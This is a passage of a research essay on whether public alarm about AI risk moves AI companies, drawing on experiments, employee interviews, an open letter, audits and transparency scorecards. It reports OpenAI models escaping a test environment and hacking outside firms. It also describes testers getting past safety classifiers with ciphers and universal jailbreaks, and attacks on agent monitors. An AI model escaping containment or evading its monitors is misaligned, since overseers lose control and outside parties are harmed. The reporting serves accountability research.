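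Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance so that they couldn't pick out a convenient result afterwards. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how much each group worried about the different risks.

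The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi's conclusion that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

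This is good evidence against the individual-level version of the hypothesis. Apart from chance, the groups differed only in what they had read, and with so many participants chance should matter little. The polls of autumn 2026 also fit the result. In an ABC/Post/Ipsos poll in October, a month after the most heavily publicised extinction warnings so far, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Extinction, at 33%, was the least common of these fears. Reading some headlines in an experiment is much weaker exposure than months of news coverage, but the real coverage doesn't seem to have crowded out the other worries.

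The experiments can't settle whether concern about one kind of harm draws institutions' attention and money away from the other, because participants didn't have to divide a limited resource. They could say they were very worried about both. An editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose how much to give each.

But budgets sometimes grow. If alarm about catastrophe cut the share of AI grants that goes to present harms from 60% to 40%, work on those harms would still get more money than before as long as total grants grew by more than half. So researchers could test the institutional version by counting the hearings, grants and articles on each kind of harm before and after a surge of alarm, and comparing totals as well as shares. September 2026 would be an obvious period to study first.

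### Which warnings make people want to act

People who worry about AI may still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages about AI were most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, including the Seismic Foundation and the consultancy Blue State, and they openly argue for mobilising the public.

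In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the participant chose the most and least compelling. Participants saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages each time. A message does well if people often choose it as the most compelling and seldom as the least compelling.

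Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 put it slightly higher, at fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues think existential risk ranked last because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives.

The ranking doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail. It would look the same whether the jobs messages got 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and the extinction messages got 10, or the extinction messages persuaded nobody. Everyone in the test saw a message, so there was no baseline to distinguish these cases. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. The low average for mental health, for example, came mostly from a single line about a chatbot therapist.

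The participants also only chose between sentences. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is some evidence against relying on concern about jobs to get people to act.

Later evidence is also mixed. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that three years of publicity about extinction had produced no mass mobilisation, and their own survey of five countries in June 2025 found that people ranked AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. By spring 2026, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), two fears about AI had entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of what Americans fear: AI harming the political process, in third place, and AI hurting the economy, in seventh. These findings fit the advice to talk about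 familiar dangers. But Coxon's message, which made AI risk a national issue that September, was about extinction. Perhaps an insider who gives up a job sends a stronger signal than any wording can, and a test of anonymous sentences would miss that effect.

Mobilising people about jobs may not make the labs safer. People angry about jobs will demand retraining, compensation or limits on automation, and a lab could meet all of those demands without checking whether its next model helps people make biological weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues expect everyday worries to create demand for broader measures against AI risk. They may be right, but their message test provides no evidence either way.

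### Fear and what to do about it

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly outside AI. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 papers, covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 participants. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

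On average, the frightening messages worked, with an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. A typical person in the frightened group ended up further in the recommended direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was modest but dependable, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no identifiable circumstances in which fear backfired. This counts against the idea that people simply reject messages about death, although presumably few of the studies involved a danger as large and unfamiliar as human extinction.

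Fear worked better when the message presented the danger as severe and likely to affect the audience. It also worked better when the message told people they could do something effective about the danger, and when it recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, rather than a habit they had to keep up.

Many AI warnings meet the first condition and neglect the others. Someone who hears that a few companies may destroy the world learns that the danger is severe, but not what an ordinary person could do about it this week. A warning fits the research much better if it ends by asking people to phone their representative about a particular bill, or asking an engineer to turn down a job offer from a lab that has dropped its safety tests. Each is a single action that reaches a company through a channel that can affect it.

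Keeping up the pressure takes continued effort, as a habit does, and people usually stop following recommendations that require it. A lab that waits three months for a boycott to fade is relying on this. The market models had the same weakness under different assumptions, since users stopped checking as soon as products became safe.

### Who changes their mind

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the effect of a warning much longer than a headline. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. People answered an anonymous survey before and after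 the event.

Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. Of these, 29 gave a higher estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. The average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

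This audience was very different from the general public. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate was already around 50% before Soares spoke. The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from sitting in a room full of worried people or from wanting to please the speaker. Forty people answered only the first survey. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the matched group would make the talk look more persuasive than it was. One of the two researchers was the speaker, though his co-author's questions gave the audience the other side.

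Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimates and none raised them. After about an hour, the less knowledgeable group had also become noticeably more confident in their answers. Ten experts are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is what Kuran and Sunstein's theory of availability cascades would predict.

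In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) reports similar results from a larger survey of 111 AI experts. The experts also responded to readings on AI safety, which had little clear effect on their views. Those who were least worried were also the least familiar with basic AI safety ideas. Their unfamiliarity may have kept them from worrying, or they may not have read about the danger because they didn't believe in it.

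If people inside the labs resemble these experts, general warnings will change few of their minds. Alarm would then have to reach the company through less informed people, such as customers and voters. But an engineer who has often heard the argument that AI might kill everyone could still be shocked to learn that their own employer skipped a test last month, though no experiment has tested this.

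### What people say and what they do

Polls and experiments measure beliefs and stated preferences, which seem only weakly linked to customers' behaviour. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly in between. The share who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in the last year. Over the same period, about half the country remained more concerned than excited about AI, and a steady majority distrusted the companies. Young adults, whose worry has grown fastest, are among the most likely to use the products.

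People can behave like this without being hypocrites. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally. A student may believe that chatbots are ruining education and still use one for an essay, since abstaining alone would hurt her grade without fixing the problem. She might gladly vote for a rule that bound everyone. This kind of worry is more likely to affect politics, where candidates campaigned on AI in the 2026 midterms, than a lab's sales.

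None of this shows how a company responds to worry. To measure that, researchers would have to experiment on companies. They could, for instance, publish safety reviews of some randomly chosen AI products, send the reviews of others privately to their makers, and see which makers fixed faults sooner. There are too few frontier labs for such an experiment, but it could use the thousands of smaller firms that now sell products built on the labs' models.

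## What people inside the companies say moves them

Researchers can also ask employees what has persuaded their managers to pay for safety. Most of the people they have interviewed do "responsible AI" work, which covers fairness, privacy, transparency and sometimes safety. Their employers mostly build or use more conventional AI than the frontier labs do, such as systems that score loan applicants.

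### What gets the work funded

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Of the 26, 21 were in the United States. They most often said that their employers acted after catastrophic media coverage, or because the media had become less tolerant of the way things were. Legal compliance also helped. Some practitioners used the press as a threat, asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" (ProPublica is an American investigative newsroom.)

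Despite this pressure, companies had done little to organise the work. Eleven of the 26 people did it as volunteers on top of their jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. In several cases a company created a full-time team only after volunteers investigated possible bias in a model that was about to go into use.

For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023. All 16 named fear of bad press as a major motivator, 13 named customers, and nearly all named the need to comply with the law. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures ready. Good press motivated hardly anyone. The one notable exception was an organisation that had won a public ethics award and wanted to live up to it.

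These counts don't measure how much bad press mattered. A person who mentioned it may have meant that it decided a budget, or only that it came up in a meeting. Wang and colleagues also set out to learn from past successes, so their interviews can't show how often bad press changes nothing. Ten of the 16 said that responsible AI still came second to a product's usefulness and the company's finances. One doubted that any company would care much about it "until it starts hurting their wallets".

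Fear of the press also made some companies more secretive. One participant's employer was working on responsible AI but refused to discuss it or do anything visible because it might attract criticism. Another participant said companies fear even weak lawsuits because the court process could expose embarrassing documents. That fear could lead a company either to fix its faults or to stop recording them.

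The prospect of stricter rules can change how companies behave. Some participants said their employers did more than the existing rules required, either to prepare for stricter ones or to persuade regulators that stricter ones were unnecessary. Voters' worries can influence companies in this way even if no bill passes. But five participants also described real or imagined legal pressure making it harder to act responsibly. For instance, a company that isn't allowed to record its customers' race will struggle to check whether its model treats races equally.

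### Quick fixes and lasting structures

Rakova and colleagues called the companies they studied "reactive". If that were still true, outside attention would lead companies to fix problems after each scandal and do little else, but later research is more encouraging. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, developers typically tested a model for fairness because of a public incident or because one employee cared. From 2023 onwards, many practitioners described established testing procedures, specialised jobs and, in some cases, documentation duties that counted towards their performance targets. Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

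The claim that attention brings only quick fixes fits 2019 better than recent years. It is much less clear that attention built the new structures. Practitioners also credit regulation, including rules that had not yet taken effect, and customers who asked for more transparent systems. Public worry may have made those rules more likely, but an engineer who hears from the legal department that a new law is coming can't tell how much that worry contributed.

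Some of the structures may also be mere formalities. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Even in finance, healthcare and hiring, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, companies often required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. Deng and colleagues warn that this may be symbolic compliance. Their finding reflects poorly on the industry, even though five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft Research, which might have made them more lenient.

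In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues describe how a company can have an ethics team and mostly ignore it. They interviewed 25 people, mainly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Senior leaders set launch dates, product managers controlled the time and money, and the ethics workers had to rely on persuasion. One former intern said his team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence concrete enough to prove this. A damaging news story can quickly supply that kind of evidence, which may be why practitioners find other companies' scandals useful.

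Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

The interviewees agreed that regulation would make leaders take the work seriously, especially if it came with fines. They may be right, but as ethics workers they would also gain authority and bigger budgets from it. The findings also depend on who agreed to talk. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Those who refused may have had worse experiences than those who talked, or less eventful ones.

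### Lab employees ask for a way to slow down

Deng and colleagues say that researchers still need to study frontier labs, where the pace and the stakes may change how people behave. Lab employees made their largest public statement of their views, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

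The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day. Of its 1,134 entries, 267 were anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Senior signatories included Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Less senior signatories included a recruiter, a network engineer and an account executive. Many gave their title only as "Member of Technical Staff", which doesn't reveal their rank.

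OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the statement as companies, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their endorsement is a strong sign of agreement but weak evidence that employees can pressure their employers, because the staff weren't forcing company leaders to do something they opposed. The signatories also addressed a government, where they had some effect. A week later, Gottheimer (2026) cited the letter in calling for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, a statement from his congressional office.

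### Why lab employees worry

Many of the signatories who left comments described things they had seen at work. This suggests that public alarm was not what frightened the labs' employees, which makes the statement weaker evidence that alarm works. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the initial training of Anthropic's models, wrote that the models do more of that work every month. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, wrote that safety teams have to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt that competition was forcing all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks.

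Others had a recent security breach in mind. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the breach as a reason for signing. An event like this can frighten the public and engineers at the same time without either group influencing the other.

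Many lab researchers were worried well before that. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, and four others had previously. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All the current lab employees said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and that these discussions were welcome. One former lab researcher thought people inside took the idea more seriously mainly because they had seen the technology advance firsthand.

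Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Some participants also pointed out that "deep believers" tend to join the labs, and sceptics among them noted that labs have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. The employees may still be right, but they might be just as worried if the public had never heard of AI risk, so their alarm can't be credited to public alarm.

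Public interest could still make worried employees more willing to object, because journalists would listen and voters would care about the answer. Employees may also become the only people who can raise some objections if companies or governments keep the most capable systems for their own use, where no customer or outside reviewer would see them. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected this to become more common.

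### The resignations of 2026

Several researchers went further and quit. In February 2026, Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that people responsible for safety guardrails at leading labs had publicly left their jobs within a week. Two departures that month attracted particular attention:

- Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained in a *New York Times* essay that people had confided their most private worries to the chatbot, and that advertising would tempt the company to exploit them.
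- Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in an open letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, AI among them. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern what people actually do.

Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July and later left Anthropic. He said he didn't want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to build systems that might be impossible to control, according to Axios. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

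Some of these complaints would have been easier for a company to resolve than others. OpenAI could have satisfied Hitzig by dropping the advertisements, at a financial cost it could estimate. Sharma's letter contained no such demand, and Anthropic could have satisfied Coxon only by leaving the race or persuading its rivals to slow down too. An employee who threatens to resign over one decision therefore has a better chance of changing what the company does than one who objects to the whole enterprise, although a resignation over the whole enterprise may alarm the public more.

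### Do companies fear losing talent?

Wiblin's case for pressure depends on companies changing course because they fear losing good employees. For that to happen, employees must care enough to leave, managers must expect them to, and keeping them must be worth more to the company than what it gives up by changing course.

There is decent evidence that unhappy employees leave. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had left their organisations by October 2020, though not necessarily in protest. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had quit the company where he started the AI ethics work because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with nobody to protect him. His employer didn't reform to keep him, and so lost the person most likely to object.

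Suppose that 40 of a lab's 100 researchers would protest if it skipped a safety test. If ten of them resign and only two of their ten replacements would protest, the lab has 32 potential protesters left. The threat of resignation may have restrained the lab, but once the ten have gone, they help only if replacing them hurt the lab or if their public statements bring pressure from elsewhere.

There is much less evidence that employers respond. Wang and colleagues asked what had led companies to take responsible AI more seriously, and none of their 16 participants mentioned collective action or activism. Seven did say that publicity about companies mistreating or disbanding their responsible AI teams gave other companies a reason to set themselves apart. A careful lab might similarly use a rival's bad publicity to recruit the people it drove away.

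These interviews may understate the power of frontier researchers, who are scarcer than most engineers and whom several rich employers are competing to hire. But scarcity doesn't guarantee influence. *Trust Me, Big Tech Has Stopped Taking AI Safety Seriously* (RealClearPolitics, 2026) summarises a November 2026 piece in *The Guardian* in which an anonymous insider wrote that the industry was sidelining trust, safeguarding and privacy in favour of profit. Readers can't check an anonymous account, but this one would be surprising if fear of losing staff had transformed the industry.

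The claim that the need for talent makes labs more responsible is plausible, but for now it rests mostly on what advocates and employees believe. The labs' personnel records would provide better evidence. The claim would look strong if candidates turned down more job offers after a safety scandal and managers then cited recruitment as a reason to delay a release. It would look weak if candidates accepted offers at the usual rate, or if managers just raised salaries.

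### Warnings to investors

Companies also describe their motives indirectly when they tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic acknowledged a reputational incentive when it warned that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results. This warning is more credible than a remark in an interview because it appears in a document for which the company is legally answerable.

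These risk disclosures are still weak evidence about conduct. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves in case investors later complain that nobody warned them, so they have reason to list a danger whether or not they act on it. Anthropic's list ran to 93 pages. A researcher could learn more by checking whether companies that add AI-related reputational damage to the risks in their annual reports hire more safety testers, or only more lawyers, the following year.

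## Audits and scorecards of company conduct

Interviews depend on what employees know and are willing to say. An auditor can instead test a company's product, publish the results, and test the product again later. If the company has fixed the product's faults by then, and similar companies that nobody criticised have not fixed theirs, the criticism probably helped.

### Naming some companies and not others

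*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) came closest to making this comparison. It followed up Gender Shades, an audit in which Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. In May 2017 the worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while all three misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru made the results public in February 2018 and named the companies.

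That August, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades hadn't covered. The table gives each product's overall error rate and the gap between its error rates for the groups it served worst and best.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 (points) | Gap, 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
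| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies improved, and error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. But Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

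This suggests that naming companies works, but the lack of earlier results for Amazon and Kairos is a serious weakness. They might have improved just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't pick them at random. Kairos had taken a public interest in Gender Shades, and Amazon was promoting face recognition to the police. Still, a coincidence seems unlikely, because all three named companies released new versions within about 190 days, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced theirs.

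The added effect of the publicity is harder to judge. The auditors had sent their results to the companies on December 19, 2017, more than seven weeks before *The New York Times* reported them. By the time of the public launch, IBM already had an updated product to show. The private warning may therefore have been enough to prompt IBM's update, although IBM also knew the results would soon be public.

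The audit was unusually hard to ignore. It measured a specific fault that a company could fix, apparently by collecting more varied photographs. It named several rivals at once, so none wanted to be the last to improve. The auditors also needed no special permission, because they used the products as any paying software developer would.

The outside retest also gave the public a check on IBM's more flattering figure. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only answers to which its program gave a confidence score of at least 99%.

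These products are no longer current, and later events make the success look narrower. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The companies had fixed the fault the auditors measured, but related faults remained across the industry. IBM's attempt to build a more diverse collection of faces also created a new problem, because it used photographs from the website Flickr without asking the people in them.

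Not every company fixes its product after an audit names it. When the follow-up study named Amazon, the company attacked the research methods. Amazon did pause police use of its face recognition for at least a year in June 2020, but this was during large protests for racial equality, when it was under far more pressure than an academic paper could exert.

### Scorecards over several years

A scorecard can cover much more of what a company does than Gender Shades, which tested a single skill, and researchers can repeat it every year. The longest-running scorecard for AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on whether they publish 100 pieces of information about their main models, such as where the training data came from and which risks they tested for. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe its first three editions in *The 2025 Foundation Model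 Transparency Index*.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six |

The scores didn't rise and fall with public worry. In Pew's polls, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI throughout this period, while the average score rose by 21 points and then fell by 17.

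Attention to the index itself explains the first rise better. The 2023 edition got press coverage, and European lawmakers drew on it for the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. But the researchers also changed their method in 2024 by asking companies to fill in a report, in which companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. The public did learn something new, so the rise wasn't just a statistical illusion. It shows that companies will disclose more when researchers ask them specific questions and are about to publish a ranking, which is different from responding to public fear.

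The gains didn't last, though the real fall was smaller than the drop in average scores. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same in 2025, and 55 were new. Some questions became harder. A company could previously earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The 2025 edition also scored several secretive companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14.

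These changes don't account for all of the decline. Every company faced the same new questions in 2025, so the questions can't easily explain why Amazon lost only 2 points while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped publishing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company among the top scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but did not in 2025.

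The total score is also a poor guide to safety, because a company can earn points for publishing its organisation chart or its water use. The answers about risks and mitigations (the safeguards a company builds into a model) matter much more for responsible development. The next table combines the risk and mitigation scores from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and the 2025 edition for the six companies that appeared in all three editions.

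| Company | Risks, 2023 | Risks, 2025 | Mitigations, 2023 | Mitigations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 29% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Amazon | 0% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Anthropic | 29% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Google | 29% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Meta | 57% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 57% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Four of the six companies published more about both subjects in 2025 than in 2023, though OpenAI's three-point rise on risks is too small to be meaningful. Each score is based on only five to seven questions, so one extra disclosure can raise it by as much as 20 points. The questions changed here too, but they mostly became more specific, so the rises are more believable than the falls.

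The companies remained most secretive about training data and computing power, where openness could hurt them most, rather than becoming more secretive about everything. Wan and colleagues point out that a company facing copyright lawsuits has a good reason not to list what it trained its model on. Outside pressure can reduce disclosure when the disclosure would be evidence against the company.

The rankings may also reflect reputational incentives. The five large companies in the study that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. This matches the interviews, in which practitioners said their employers responded to bad press but hardly ever to good press. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses,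 which may ask for documents that ordinary users never read.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has 33 indicators in six domains (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*), covers more of what companies do about safety than the transparency index does. That makes it a closer measure of responsible development than transparency alone. It also assesses each company separately, so it can reward a careful one. But the Institute campaigns on AI risk, which makes it easier for a company to dismiss a bad result. As with the transparency index, a better result in a later edition would be convincing only if the company had improved on questions that hadn't changed.

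### Promises and practice

A company can publish a lot without doing what it promised. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well all 16 had kept these commitments.

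The study split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point for each question on which the researchers found enough evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Leaks and press reports did not count. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

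Results varied a lot between commitments. At least one company earned full marks on six of the eight. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company left its models unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A few of the signatories hardly develop models, and companies have some reason to keep quiet about security. But 8 of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index described how they protect their weights, some of them for the first time because the index's researchers had asked, which weakens secrecy as an excuse.

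High scores are just as ambiguous. Nobody measured the companies before they signed, so OpenAI may have earned much of its 83% for things it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have changed six months after making a commitment. They also recommend that commitments specify what would count as keeping them, because many of the White House commitments were so vague that nothing a company did would clearly violate them.

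Safety frameworks have the same problem. These are companies' own policies on which model abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if one appears. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

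Those numbers depend heavily on the standard used, and a young industry will look bad next to one that has been learning from accidents for 70 years. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best practice that any of its competitors had already adopted on each criterion, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing new practices.

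The wording of the frameworks also gives companies a lot of discretion. Many qualify important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". No company scored even 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments were weaker in later versions, without a clear explanation.

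California's law may unintentionally encourage vague commitments, because the state can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A company that writes "we will pause" and then carries on risks a fine, which it could probably avoid by writing "we may consider pausing" instead.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined whether each passage of OpenAI's April 2025 framework demanded an action, requested it, encouraged it or merely allowed it. They concluded that the framework requested, but did not demand, tests for three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A group of OpenAI leaders could recommend safeguards, but the chief executive could reject their advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

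The finding about the chief executive matters because it means that a determined leader could release a model despite the framework. The claim that the framework required nothing is weaker. Coggins and colleagues note that it is only a PDF file, but by that standard hardly any company policy could require anything. Whether staff treat a policy as binding depends on what happens to people who ignore it, which nobody can learn from the text.

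### Telling disclosure from symbolic compliance

If compliance were symbolic, companies would publish many general statements and much less that outsiders could check. The 2025 transparency index shows roughly this pattern.

| What the company published | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| A list of its safeguards | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
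| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests | 1 |
| Enough detail for outsiders to repeat its tests of safeguards | 0 |

The numbers in the table fall steadily as the claims become easier to disprove. Symbolic compliance could explain this, but companies also have other reasons to withhold details. Publishing a bad test result gives evidence to anyone who later sues the company, and explaining exactly how it tests its safeguards may help people get around them. Companies with good safety practices could therefore show the same pattern.

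Public documents can't show which explanation is right. The White House study can show that a company says it has tested its models, and the two framework studies can show how firmly it has promised to keep testing them. Somebody has to see the models and the records to find out whether the tests were any good.

The agreement between these studies is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because a small group of experts is doing much of the checking. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both the transparency index and the White House study, whose method came from the index. Several people from SaferAI contributed to more than one of the recent papers on auditing. This overlap doesn't make the studies wrong.

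### Testing that led to repairs

Better evidence of changed conduct, and of responsible development in the strict sense, comes from testers to whom companies give access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in unreleased models, and that the developers dealt with these problems before release.

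*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes such testing. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the same two bodies access to unreleased versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers. The testers found several ways past them, including hiding forbidden requests in a cipher and using "universal jailbreaks", which get around a model's safeguards on almost any subject. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

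In another case, David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. He found several new weaknesses. The systems were internal, so customers and journalists could not have tested them this way.

These cases are much more specific than a rise in a score, but they also have weaknesses. The companies chose to let the testers in, so they may have been the ones most willing to fix things. People also have more reason to publicise a fault that a company repaired than one it ignored, and nobody has published a count of both. Miles Brundage leads an organisation that promotes auditing, so he has an interest in showing that auditing works.

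Today's testers aren't fully independent either. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can strongly influence when outsiders test, what they examine and what they publish. They propose four levels of assurance, and say current practice reaches the lowest level at best and the top two aren't feasible yet. At the lowest level, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out deliberate deception. The offices and badges that Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators could help, if the evaluators are free to publish what they find.

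### What six outsiders found at a distance

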